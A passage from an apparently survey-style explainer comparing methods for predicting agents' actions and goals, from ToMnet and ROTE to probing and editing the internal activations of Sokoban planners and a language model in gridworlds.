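Rabinowitz and colleagues treat this as *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. In each round of training, their neural network sees part of a different agent's history and predicts what that agent does next. They don't give the network the agents' goals or build in the assumption that agents have goals. By the end of training, the network's weights reflect what the agents have in common, which serves as a prior. A few observations of a new agent are then enough to infer how it differs from the rest.

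### How ToMnet works

The network, called ToMnet, has three parts:

- The *character network* reads the agent's past episodes. It turns each episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together.
- The *mental-state network* reads the current episode so far, along with the character summary, and produces a second summary. This one is a grid of numbers with the same layout as the gridworld, so it can record where things happened.
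- The *prediction network* combines both summaries with the current state and gives a probability for each action.

For someone walking down the office corridor, the character summary would be a learned long memory of what they did on earlier days, and the mental-state summary would be a learned short memory of today's walk up to the junction.

In symbols, with past episodes τ₁ to τₙ, current history h and current state s:

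e_char = f(τ₁) + … + f(τₙ)

e_mental = g(h, e_char)

P(a | s, h, τ₁ … τₙ) = prediction network(s, e_char, e_mental)

The researchers train all three parts together, so errors in the forecast change how the model produces the summaries as well as how it carries out the final step. They don't specify what f should record. If f recorded which action the agent took, the sum would count how often the agent took each action. ToMnet learned something close to this for the agents with fixed action probabilities. If f recorded where each episode ended, the sum would count how often the agent ended at each location.

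Adding up the episodes discards their order. Someone who went to the canteen every day last week and to the lifts every day this week would get the same character summary as someone who alternated between them, although the two people will probably do different things tomorrow.

### Agents with a favourite object

Rabinowitz and colleagues next used agents that had goals. They placed them in 11×11 grids with random walls and four coloured objects, and taking any object ended the episode. Each agent had its own fixed rewards, drawn so that one object usually gave a reward of nearly 1 and the others almost nothing. The penalty was 0.01 for a move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. The agents planned perfectly, so an observer who knew an agent's favourite object could have worked out nearly everything else about its behaviour.

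In one experiment, ToMnet was given up to ten past moves by an agent, each from a different grid, and had to predict the agent's behaviour in a new grid. Even with no past moves, it predicted the next action better than chance, since some actions can be predicted without knowing the agent's goal. It predicted that agents would leave corners, and that if walls left only one object within reach, the agent would take that object whatever its favourite was. Every agent would take it, because doing so ends the episode and avoids the penalty for further moves.

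The forecasts improved with more past moves. A rough calculation suggests why a few isolated moves can be so informative. If each move also suits each of the three other objects half the time, an average of 1.5 of those objects remain possible goals after one move, and about 0.1 after five moves in five different grids.

The researchers then made 20% of the agents lazy by raising the penalty for each move to 0.5, so they generally went for the nearest object. ToMnet received up to five complete past episodes. If an agent had made a long trip to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from anywhere in a new grid. If an agent had taken a green object that happened to be nearest, the prediction was less certain and usually favoured whatever was nearby.

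Bayes' rule supports this caution. If an agent with a strong favourite finds it nearest a quarter of the time, and a lazy agent always takes the nearest object, then one short trip raises the probability that the agent is lazy from 20% to 50%:

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5

One long trip reduces it almost to zero. ToMnet learned this distinction without being told there were two kinds of agent. The researchers show example grids rather than an overall score, so it is hard to tell how closely the network's probabilities matched the correct ones.

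### What each summary adds

To measure the value of the two summaries, Rabinowitz and colleagues used a more varied population of agents, all neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The agents earned the most reward by visiting a star-shaped subgoal before taking their favourite object. Some were blind but had a memory, some could see the 5×5 area around them but had no memory, and some could see that area and had a memory.

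The table gives the log loss on agents that were not in ToMnet's training data, converted to bits assuming the researchers used natural logarithms. The second column is the total loss for the five objects, including the star.

| What the predictor uses besides the current state | Next action | Objects taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.62 | 0.52 |
| Past episodes | 1.24 | 0.23 |
| Current episode so far | 1.41 | 0.43 |
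| Both | 1.05 | 0.20 |

Past episodes were more useful than the current one for predicting an agent's next action, and especially for predicting which objects it would take. Predicting the objects relies mostly on information about lasting preferences, so it makes sense that the current episode added little once the network had the past ones. For predicting the next action, the summaries of the past and current episodes each helped even when the other was available.

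The researchers also gave the full network the wrong agent's character summary. Its loss on the next action rose to 2.44 bits, worse than the 2.32 bits for giving all five actions equal probability. A network that relies heavily on an agent's history can therefore make very poor predictions if it confuses one agent with another.

The 120 test agents are less varied than that number suggests, because the researchers trained 30 separate networks and then relabelled the objects to give each one four different favourites. The test agents also came from the same three groups as the training agents, so the experiment measures how well ToMnet predicts the behaviour of new agents from groups it has already seen.

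When ToMnet's designers limited how much information the character summary could hold, the agents in that population with sight but no memory split into two clusters. One cluster explored by following walls on their left, and the other by following walls on their right. The designers had missed this habit, and a hand-written list of goals would have had no place to record it.

### When objects move out of sight

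Rabinowitz and colleagues adapted the *Sally–Anne test*, which psychologists use to test whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally didn't see the move predicts that she will look in the basket.

In the gridworld version, the four objects had a 10% chance of swapping places when the agent reached the star. The agent could see only two cells in each direction, while ToMnet could see the whole grid. In hand-built scenes, the agent passed its favourite blue object on the way to the star. If the swap then happened within two cells of the agent, it became much less likely to turn back toward the object's old position, but if the swap happened farther away, it turned back as often as if nothing had changed.

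Given four past episodes of each agent, ToMnet predicted both patterns for 40 agents that were not in its training data. It also predicted that an agent that missed a swap would correct its course later. Its main error was to treat the edge of the agent's view as gradual, so it predicted that distant swaps would slightly affect the agent's next move.

The researchers got similar results from a version of ToMnet that had never seen a swap in training. They conclude that a network can learn to allow for false beliefs just by watching competent agents that see only part of their world. At least some of the result has a simpler explanation. A network could learn that an agent's next move depends mostly on what is close to it and where it has recently been. This rule would also make distant swaps unimportant, and it gives the right forecast here without a separate record of what the agent thinks.

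A later version of ToMnet did predict agents' beliefs. The researchers trained the agents to state where they thought each object was, and then trained ToMnet to predict those statements from the agents' behaviour. Agents with a narrower view held more false beliefs, and ToMnet's predictions reflected this. But the method requires labels for the agents' beliefs, and the researchers acknowledge that an observer of people would rarely have them.

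### Predicting from remembered instances

For every experiment with goals or beliefs, ToMnet trained for two million batches of 16 examples. Nguyen and Gonzalez built an observer that has no such training and relies instead on its memory of the agent it is watching. They based it on *instance-based learning theory*, an account of how people make decisions from experience.

Each memory, or instance, records a state, an action and an outcome. Its activation depends on how often and how recently the observer came across it:

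A_i = ln Σ (t − t′)^(−0.5) + noise

Here t is the present time, and the sum covers every earlier time t′ at which the observer met that instance. The probability of retrieving a memory rises with its activation. With the usual settings, and ignoring the noise, something seen one step ago is about seven times as likely to be retrieved as something seen four steps ago. The observer then values each action by averaging its remembered outcomes, weighted by these probabilities, and predicts the action with the highest value.

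The cells and objects are in different places in a new grid, so the observer can't rely on remembered moves alone. It first infers which object the agent prefers from the objects the agent took before, then predicts a path to that object. The observer thus infers a goal explicitly, but by a simpler method than inverse planning.

Nguyen and Gonzalez tested the observer on 100 reinforcement-learning agents in each of two kinds of grid, easy and hard. In easy grids, the best object was at most one step farther away than the nearest alternative. In hard grids, it was at least four steps farther. There were four directions and four objects, so guessing would score 25%.

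| Grid | Next action | Object taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 55% | 60% |
| Random | 45% | 53% |
| Hard | 34% | 35% |

These scores have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the results in hard grids are barely better than guessing. One reason is that the agents often mistakenly took a nearer, less valuable object there. An observer that correctly identified the favourite would then predict wrongly.

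The researchers gave a similar task to 198 people and found no statistically significant difference between their accuracy and the observer's. This is modest evidence that people predict in the same way, because two methods can have similar average accuracy but make different errors. People had also watched only 20 episodes, while the observer had watched 500. The participants' scores on a questionnaire about false beliefs, perspective-taking and reasoning about other people's thoughts did not correlate with how well they predicted the agents' actions.

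In a version of the object-swap test, the observer learned how often agents went back to the old position after swaps at different distances. It was given the distance, so its task was easier than ToMnet's and fairly close to counting. The method worked for agents that were looking for something. But random agents rarely went back whether or not they could have seen the swap, and the observer inferred from this that they had seen it.

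### Writing programs that explain behaviour

People can sometimes predict what others will do without thinking about what they want. A driver who sees a pedestrian at a crossing can expect them to wait for the green light and then walk, without wondering where they are going. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts like this, and that an observer can represent these scripts as short computer programs.

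Their method, ROTE, gives a language model the agent's recent observations and actions and asks it to write 30 Python programs that could have produced them. A program can keep track of what it is doing, so it can patrol a wall until it meets a corner and then turn. ROTE weights the programs by Bayes' rule:

P(λ | h) ∝ P(λ) × Π_t P(a_t | o_t, λ)

Here λ is a program, h is the history, and o_t is what the agent could observe at time t. The prior P(λ) is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text, which usually favours shorter programs. The programs are deterministic, but agents make mistakes, so ROTE gives the action a program chooses a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the other actions. It then runs the programs on the current state and predicts the action with the most weighted support. If a program rarely matches the observed actions, ROTE replaces it.

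The crossing shows how a script differs from a goal. Suppose an agent enters from the west and turns north at the centre. The programs "go to the north end" and "turn left at the centre" both fit every move. If the agent next enters from the east, the first program predicts a turn north and the second a turn south, so with equal priors each direction gets about half the probability. If ε is 0.06 and there are four possible moves, a turn north has probability 0.94 under the first program and 0.02 under the second. If the agent then turns north, the first program's weight rises from 50% to 98%.

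*Rational Inverse Reasoning* also uses programs, but they describe the agent's goal, and a planner then computes the moves. ROTE's programs produce the moves directly, so they take very little computation to run once the language model has written them. ROTE is therefore much faster than direct prompting at predicting a long sequence, though it is slower for a single step.

### Ten scripts and the people who acted them out

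Jha and colleagues wrote ten scripts for agents in a 10×10 grid with walls and coloured blocks. Some were simple routines, such as moving up and down, circling the outer wall or weaving through the grid like a snake. Others planned a route to complete a particular task, such as carrying a green block to a corner. Each script produced 100 episodes of 50 steps.

Ten people then acted out their own interpretations of the ten scripts, without seeing the code. A third test used a simulated home, where language-model agents did chores such as tidying up toys and the observer had to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next.

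The table gives each method's best accuracy across the three language models tested and, for ROTE, across its several versions. The first two columns cover about ten actions ahead, and the last covers one. Direct prompting asks the language model what the agent will do. AutoToM has a language model propose goals and beliefs, then applies Bayes' rule.

| Method | Scripted agents | People acting out scripts | Agents in the home |
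| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Direct prompting | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Guessing | 17% | 17% | 5% |

ROTE also beat *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to copy the actions in a set of examples. In the grid, that network learned from 900 episodes of the same ten scripts, while ROTE was given only the start of the current episode. The network's design was based on ToMnet but had no summary of an agent's past episodes, so the comparison doesn't test ToMnet as a whole.

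The comparison with inverse planning is weak because AutoToM hardly worked in these experiments. It scored 0% with two of the three language models, well below chance, which suggests that it failed to give usable answers. With people, direct prompting also did little better than chance, so these methods were not hard to beat.

The setting also suited ROTE because the people were acting out assigned scripts rather than pursuing their own aims. The results are good evidence that programs can predict routine behaviour from a short history, but much weaker evidence about what people do when they are free to choose.

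After observing a scripted agent for 20 steps, ROTE also predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different layout, using the same programs with the same weights. It was less accurate than in the original layout but still more accurate than the other methods.

In separate studies, 25 people predicted the next five actions of the human players, and others predicted those of the scripted agents. ROTE's overall accuracy was close to theirs, and Jha and colleagues describe it as human-level. ROTE predicted better when the players were acting out repetitive scripts, such as going up and down or tracing an L shape. People were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol of the grid and tasks with a clear purpose, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The people had also seen three earlier episodes by the same agent, which ROTE had not.

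Some of ROTE's errors came from the language models. In one example, the model described a patrolling agent as exploring at random. One of the programs it wrote had the agent pick up any block it was standing on and otherwise move in a random open direction.

The tests used only small language models, with between 8 and 16 billion parameters. On scripted agents, the best version of ROTE scored 52% with a model specialised for code, but only 31% with a general model of the same size. The leading models of 2026 are far better at writing programs, so ROTE would probably score higher with them. But stronger models would also improve direct prompting and AutoToM, so ROTE's lead could grow or shrink.

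### Goals under another name

These methods can learn to represent goals without a hand-written theory of them. Rabinowitz and colleagues restricted ToMnet's character summary to two numbers and plotted them for 100 agents. The agents fell into groups according to their favourite object, even when the network's only task was to predict the next action.

This is unsurprising, because the favourite object was the only lasting difference between the agents. The positions of the walls and objects changed from grid to grid, and the agents all planned in the same way. A network can't predict such agents well from their history unless its summary separates those with different favourites. By Baltieri and colleagues' reasoning, an observer must remember at least whatever changes the probabilities of future actions, which in this population is the goal.

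For the same reason, ToMnet records an agent's goals only when they help predict its actions. Blind agents also had favourite objects but couldn't pursue them, and the parts of the summary that recorded preferences stayed at their default values for these agents.

ROTE's programs can also contain goals, even if nobody labels them as goals. For example, a program that finds the nearest green block and plans a route to it has the goal of reaching that block. The language model was also trained on a lot of text about what people want, so part of ROTE's theory of behaviour comes from that text.

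A learned goal may be hard to find or change. An observer who uses inverse planning can delete a goal from the list or raise its prior, whereas ToMnet encodes preferences in unlabelled numbers. Doering and colleagues object that predictors trained only for accuracy don't represent the mental states that cause behaviour. Their network has separate outputs for beliefs and desires, so people can inspect and edit both.

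Explicit labels can also help a system act on its predictions. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a cooking-game partner's next intention, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. A cooperating agent used these predictions to match a new partner to the most similar group of familiar ones and choose a strategy suited to that group. The agent did best when the networks predicted 44 detailed intentions, but only slightly worse when they predicted the six basic actions instead. Most of the information about a partner's strategy was therefore available without labels for its intentions.

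### Agents and situations outside the training data

A learned observer can fail when the patterns it learned no longer hold. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) compared an extended version of ToMnet with an inverse-planning model that had a built-in planner and physics simulator. Each model received animations of an agent jumping over walls, crossing gaps or choosing between objects. It then rated how surprising two possible continuations were, and scored a point if it gave the unreasonable one the higher rating. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people averaged 91%.

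| What the test contained | Extended ToMnet | Inverse planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of trial seen in training | 90% | 96% |
| A kind of trial left out of training | 65% | 94% |
| A whole scenario left out of training | 71% | 94% |

One type of trial that was left out showed an agent going straight through a solid wall. The network had seen many agents take short routes to their goals, but in 95% of these trials it rated going through the wall as no more surprising than a sensible route.

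The network's high score on familiar trials was partly due to a shortcut. In two of the four kinds of trial about preferences, the agent always chose the object that was easier to reach, and the network got all of these right. In the other two, both objects were equally hard to reach, so the network had to use the agent's earlier choices. It was right 57% of the time on one kind and 67% on the other.

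The inverse-planning model had a large advantage because its designers built in knowledge about objects and efficient movement, which the network had to learn from 1,920 training trials. Far more varied training might have narrowed the gap. But the inverse-planning model also needs an accurate reconstruction of the scene and a working model of its physics. Shu and colleagues note that these may not be available outside a simulation.

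More variety in training seems to help with unfamiliar agents. In the hardest kitchen of the cooking game, Ni and colleagues increased the number of training partners from 5 to 75 and tested their system with 25 new ones. As the pool grew, the system's results improved more than those of a single agent trained to work with everybody. They measured how well the pairs cooked together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better predictions. The new partners had also learned the game in the same way as the training partners, but with different rewards, so they were much more like the training partners than a person who has never seen the kitchen would be.

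## Reading the agent's internal computation

If the agent is a program, an observer may be able to read its internal state as well as watch it from outside. Suppose the agent in the crossing stores its destination in a variable. An observer who can read the variable can predict every move, including the turn at the centre, without any record of the agent's past behaviour.

This works because an agent's past can affect what it does in a given state only through something it has kept. If m stands for everything stored inside the agent, then

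P(a | s, m, h) = P(a | s, m)

so the history h adds nothing once the observer knows both the visible state s and the internal state m. If "the current state" includes m, the present moment is enough again. In Baltieri and colleagues' coin example, an observer who could read which of its three memory states the controller was in would not have to work it out from past actions.

Even in principle, reading m is not enough to predict what the agent will do. The observer also has to know how the agent turns m into actions, and forecasts several steps ahead depend on what the agent will see on the way. The agent may not have chosen a destination yet. If it picks an exit at random when it reaches the centre, the observer can't read its choice before then.

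Anyone who has a copy of a program or neural network can inspect its internal computation. A conventional program may have a variable named "destination", but a neural network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, are unlabeled.

### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. To build one, researchers run the agent many times, record its activations g, and note the property they care about, such as which way the agent turned later. They then fit a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k. In a linear probe, the score for each answer is

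score_k = w_k · g

and the probe picks the answer with the highest score.

If a probe is highly accurate, the activations contain the information it was trained to predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this information may be left over from earlier processing, and that the network may never use it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses the risk that a complex probe could find patterns that play no part in the network's own computation. Researchers therefore often keep probes small and compare them with probes that get only the agent's input.

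*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for a goal inside a network that had learned to find cheese near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Eleven of the 128 channels (grids of activations) in a middle layer marked where the cheese was. Setting one activation in one of these channels to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze.

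These channels are of limited help to an observer, who can already see the cheese but needs to know whether the network will go to it or to the corner. The researchers predicted this from three distances in the maze, without looking inside the network, and were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

### Reading a plan or running a copy

Chung and colleagues made what they believe is the first formal comparison of how predictable different kinds of trained agent are. They tested two ways of using access to an agent to predict its actions. In the *inner-state approach*, which they compare to reading an animal's neurons, the predictor receives part of the agent's current computation along with the visible state and the action the agent has just chosen. In the *simulation approach*, which they compare to putting an animal in a simulated world and watching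 it, a copy of the agent runs for five steps in a learned model of the world, and the predictor receives the result.

Researchers trained four agents to play Sokoban. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, plan by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. DRC and IMPALA have no such model, though DRC still behaves as if it plans and IMPALA does not. The researchers then trained predictors on up to 50,000 recorded moves to forecast an agent's next five actions, or whether it would reach a marked tile within those five actions.

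| Agent | What the predictor could read | Effect on predicting actions | Effect on predicting the tile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero | The sequence of moves it had explored most | Large gain | Large gain |
| Thinker | All the sequences it had tried out | Large gain | Large gain |
| DRC | Its memory | Moderate gain | None |
| IMPALA | One late layer of activations | Smaller gain | None |

With MuZero's plan, the predictor got all five actions right 87% of the time, up from 40%. If errors were independent, that would mean about 97% accuracy per action instead of 83%. Reading DRC and IMPALA probably didn't help with predictions about the tile because the tile didn't affect their reward, so they weren't trained to track it.

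Simulation worked even better. The learned model of Sokoban was so accurate that the copies of DRC and IMPALA did almost exactly what the originals did, and the forecasts from these simulations beat the ones based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans.

The researchers then made the world hard to model by shrinking the model, cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves at random, or displaying the agent up to one step from its true position. Action forecasts from simulation generally got worse by more than forecasts from plans. A copy of the agent in a faulty world encounters situations that were absent from its training and may behave oddly, whereas a planner can choose sensible moves even if some details of the world are wrong. Neither approach was consistently better at forecasting the tile, which the small model sometimes lost altogether.

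All four agents had the same goal, to solve the puzzle, so the experiment tests hidden plans rather than hidden goals. IMPALA had no memory and always took its most likely action, and ordinary Sokoban has no randomness, so the visible state determined its next five moves. Its plan was therefore not really hidden either, and the predictor's errors came from the difficulty of learning its policy. This suggests that reading an agent's internals can reduce the computation an observer needs, even when it supplies no missing information. The predictors also had no access to the agent's past moves, so the results don't show whether reading its internals is better than observing its behavior for longer.

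### Language models in gridworlds

Two studies from 2026 examined the internal computation of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that anyone can download and run. Both gave the model a grid as text and asked for one move at a time. The model writes out its reasoning before each move, so the researchers could probe it before and after it reasoned.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used grids from 7×7 to 15×15, ranging from open rooms to mazes. One of its probes predicted the contents of each cell, producing a decoded map, and another predicted the model's next ten moves. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a single 9×9 grid in which the agent must fetch a key to open a door. The study recorded 3,194 decisions and probed for the agent's position, whether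 it had the key, and whether the door was open.

| What the probe predicted | Study | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contents of each cell | Arghal and colleagues | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | Arghal and colleagues | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Whether the agent has the key | Okcu and colleagues | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | Okcu and colleagues | 100% | 88.6% |
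| Agent's exact cell | Okcu and colleagues | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Agent's cell, to within one step | Okcu and colleagues | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The agent's activations revealed less about the grid and more about its next move after it reasoned than before. Longer plans were hard to read both before and after reasoning. The best probe got the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but of little practical use.

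Arghal and colleagues then checked how often the model's moves followed a shortest route on its decoded map. On average, 82.5% did, compared with about 87% on the real grid, so an observer who can see the real grid would predict the moves better by planning on it.

The decoded map could still explain mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model had encoded the grid incorrectly. Some of these matches are probably due to chance, because in an open grid about half of all moves lead toward the goal. The share was 82% to 88% in grids with few walls, well above chance, but only 37% in full mazes.

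Okcu and colleagues measured the same kind of agreement with a *belief–action gap*. They first estimated how much the model values each state, using a form of inverse planning on its moves. The gap is

R = max_a′ E[g(s_a′)] − E[g(s_a)]

where a is the move the model made, s_a is the state it leads to, g is the estimated value, and E averages over the positions the probe thinks possible. Suppose the probe gives a 70% chance that the agent is in a cell where going up is worth 4 and going right is worth 2, and a 30% chance that it is in one where they are worth 1 and 3. Going up is worth 3.1 on average and going right 2.3, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.8.

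The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the decoded position became vaguer. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs, because the estimated values predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

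In a further test, in a grid with four rooms, a model fitted to the agent's activations predicted its actual move 45% of the time, compared with 96% when fitted to the best move instead. Part of the difference may arise because the best move depends only on the state, while the agent's choice varies from one attempt to the next. Even so, an observer who decoded the best move would often be wrong about what the agent does. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall although it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

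### Does the agent use what a probe finds?

Chung and colleagues could not tell whether DRC's memory contained a plan or just a more convenient description of the puzzle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using small probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better when given DRC's activations than when given the puzzle alone.

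They then edited the agent's plan in levels with a short route and a long one, changing the activations to mark the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never enter. Editing the last layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. Similar edits to a box's route worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random ones.

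These levels were simple and made for the purpose. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) edited the same kind of network on hard standard levels. In the table, F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if a probe detects most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

| What the probe predicted | F1 | Edits that changed the action as intended |
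| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The network clearly uses its plan for the boxes. The box probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Probes can also read the other three properties, but editing those properties had little effect. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes beyond probing and explains much of how such a network builds its plan.

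Arghal and colleagues replaced the language model's activations, one layer at a time, with activations from a grid where the best move was different. This never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but replacing the activations in every layer at once always did. This suggests that the information is spread across many layers, so a failed edit to one layer doesn't prove that the model ignores the information in that layer.

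Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. When Okcu and colleagues paired a grid with reasoning copied from another decision, the model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that fitted the copied reasoning and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. For this model, the reasoning text is part of the internal state, and an observer can read it without a probe.

An observer who only wants a forecast can sometimes use information that the agent does not use. Suppose a program in the crossing stores a record of where it entered, never uses it, and happens to go north whenever it enters from the west. The record predicts the program's turn perfectly until the program gets a new destination. Edits that change behaviour are therefore most valuable as evidence that a forecast will hold in new circumstances.

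### Plans that change

An agent may not carry out the plan it is currently using. MuZero searches again after every move and can drop its earlier plan, although over five moves this seldom spoiled the forecast. DRC sometimes changes the target it will push a box to. It also walks in circles at the start of some levels, apparently to gain time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the box probe's F1 was 51 at the start of these loops and 68 at comparable moments elsewhere, so an observer who sees the agent circling has reason to trust its current plan less.

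Okcu and colleagues tracked how the language model's decision formed by stopping it at many points in its reasoning and making it choose a move immediately. The average probability it gave its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that the preference would change again.

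Other decisions can be predicted much earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) probed two language models before they had written any reasoning, to predict whether they would use a software tool such as a search engine. The probe scored a case where the model used a tool higher than a case where it didn't more than 90% of the time. At the strongest setting, adding the "use a tool" direction to the activations or subtracting it reversed 11% to 79% of decisions. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control. The unedited model explained that it couldn't play music, but the edited one turned the volume up to 100.

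The difference probably arises because a request and a list of tools often make it obvious whether a tool will help, while finding the next step in a maze takes some reasoning. An observer could wait until the agent has decided. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that, in several families of reasoning models, probes can detect when the model has settled on its final answer.

### Who can look inside

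All these methods need access that many observers don't have. A pedestrian can't inspect the software of an approaching car, and a company that rents a language model over the internet usually can't see its activations. Simulation doesn't require interpreting the activations, but it does require a working copy of the agent and a good model of what the agent will see. Chung and colleagues point out that such a model is hard to learn for a car's camera images.

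Probes also need earlier recordings of the agent to train on, as well as access to it at the moment of prediction. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes of the agent's play, and Arghal and colleagues trained their plan probe on 3,000 journeys. A probe fitted to one network generally won't work on another, because the same activation can mean different things in each. These methods are therefore most practical for people who build or run the agent and can record it at length. Even they may disagree about whether a variable they find counts as a goal.

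## Counts and goal inference on the same test

Doering and colleagues compared several ways of using simulated pedestrians' behaviour to predict where they were going.

The simulated pedestrians have 24 possible destinations of six kinds, such as places to eat, study or exercise, with four of each. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences among the kinds and among the places of each kind. For every walk, the simulator picks a kind of activity, then a place for it that the pedestrian thinks is open, and then a route close to the shortest. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly think that up to five are closed.

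Three of the predictors matter most here:

- *Counting* ranks the places by how often the same pedestrian went there on ten earlier walks. It ignores the current walk.
- *Goal inference* uses the same count, smoothed, as its prior. It then treats each step as evidence for the places that the step brings closer. If a step leads to point v, its likelihood under goal g is proportional to exp(−β × distance from v to g).
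- The *belief–desire network* reads the ten earlier walks, five recent ones and the current path. It estimates what the pedestrian likes and which places they think are open, then predicts the destination from those estimates and the path. During training, the researchers gave it the correct preferences, beliefs and destinations.

The table shows top-1 accuracy on 480 walks. A random guess would score about 4%.

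| Share of the walk seen | Counting | Goal inference | Belief–desire network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 12.3% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 12.3% | 34.8% | 36.3% |
| 60% | 12.3% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| 90% | 12.3% | 67.7% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 12.3% | 93.1% | 55.6% |

Counting does about three times as well as guessing, but ten walks reveal little about preferences among 24 places. A pedestrian who chooses a favourite place 20% of the time goes there only twice in ten walks on average, and another place could easily get two visits by chance.

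Goal inference, the best method by the end of the walk, includes the count. Before the first step, it ranks the places exactly as counting does, and all its later gains come from the path. So the test shows how much goal inference adds to a count, not that an observer should choose one over the other.

### Why the network leads only in mid-walk

Halfway through a walk, several destinations usually still fit the path, so the prior matters a lot. The count treats all 24 places separately, whereas a network could learn that somebody who often eats in one place is more likely to eat in another, which would help when only ten walks are available. The network had also trained on about 136 walks by each of the 15 pedestrians in this test, while goal inference had only those ten walks.

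The lead is small, though. At the halfway point it is about seven walks out of 480, which could be chance. The network's accuracy also varied between training runs. In the main test, the network beat a similar one that had the same training labels but didn't have to predict through explicit beliefs and desires, but in a separate set of runs it did worse, with 19.6% against 25.3%.

At the end of the walk, the pedestrian is standing at the destination. By then goal inference has combined the evidence from every step, and the route is usually close to the shortest path to only one place. The network averages its summaries of all the steps, so the last position, which reveals the destination, has little influence. The network also gets no signal that the walk is over. Its accuracy fell when it saw the final tenth of the walk. This looks like a fault in one design rather than a limit on what networks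 can learn.

Goal inference had its own advantage because the simulated pedestrians take nearly the shortest routes, as the method assumes. Doering and colleagues treat its score as an approximate upper limit for their simulation. The score would probably be lower for real pedestrians who window-shop or get lost.

### New pedestrians and unfamiliar beliefs

The researchers repeated the test with pedestrians who were not in the training data, and with combinations of false beliefs that were not in it either. These are the scores at the halfway point:

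| Pedestrians | False beliefs | Counting | Goal inference | Belief–desire network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | Familiar | 12.3% | 34.8% | 36.3% |
| New | Familiar | 15.4% | 40.4% | 36.1% |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | 13.3% | 34.0% | 34.4% |
| New | Unfamiliar | 14.2% | 39.8% | 38.0% |

The new pedestrians seem to have been more predictable, since counting and goal inference both did better on them. When the new pedestrians' false beliefs were of a familiar kind, the network did not improve in the same way, and its lead disappeared. This fits the explanation that some of the lead came from training on the familiar pedestrians. When only a tenth of the walk was visible, the network scored 11.7% on new pedestrians and counting scored 15.4%.

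Unfamiliar beliefs made little difference to goal inference, which doesn't represent beliefs. It scored 94% at the end of the walk for both groups of pedestrians.

Beliefs also had little effect on the network's predictions. When the researchers removed the part that estimates beliefs, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full version's, but removing the part that estimates desires made accuracy much worse. One reason beliefs had so little effect is that a false belief rules out at most five of the 24 places, and often none that the pedestrian would have chosen. The network was also poor at detecting false beliefs, with an F1 of only 33 out of 100. When the researchers edited its belief estimate to mark the pedestrian's actual destination as closed, the predicted probability of that destination fell by only 1.5 percentage points on average.

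This result depends on how often beliefs change what agents do. In the example of the moved coffee machine, the agent's false belief determined every step after the centre. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) reports that modelling beliefs improved target prediction most when the agent couldn't see its target.

### From destinations to the next turn

All these scores are for predicting destinations, so they don't show how well each method would predict the next step. The count in this test also doesn't use the pedestrian's location, so a fairer comparison for next-step prediction would use a count of moves made from the same place.

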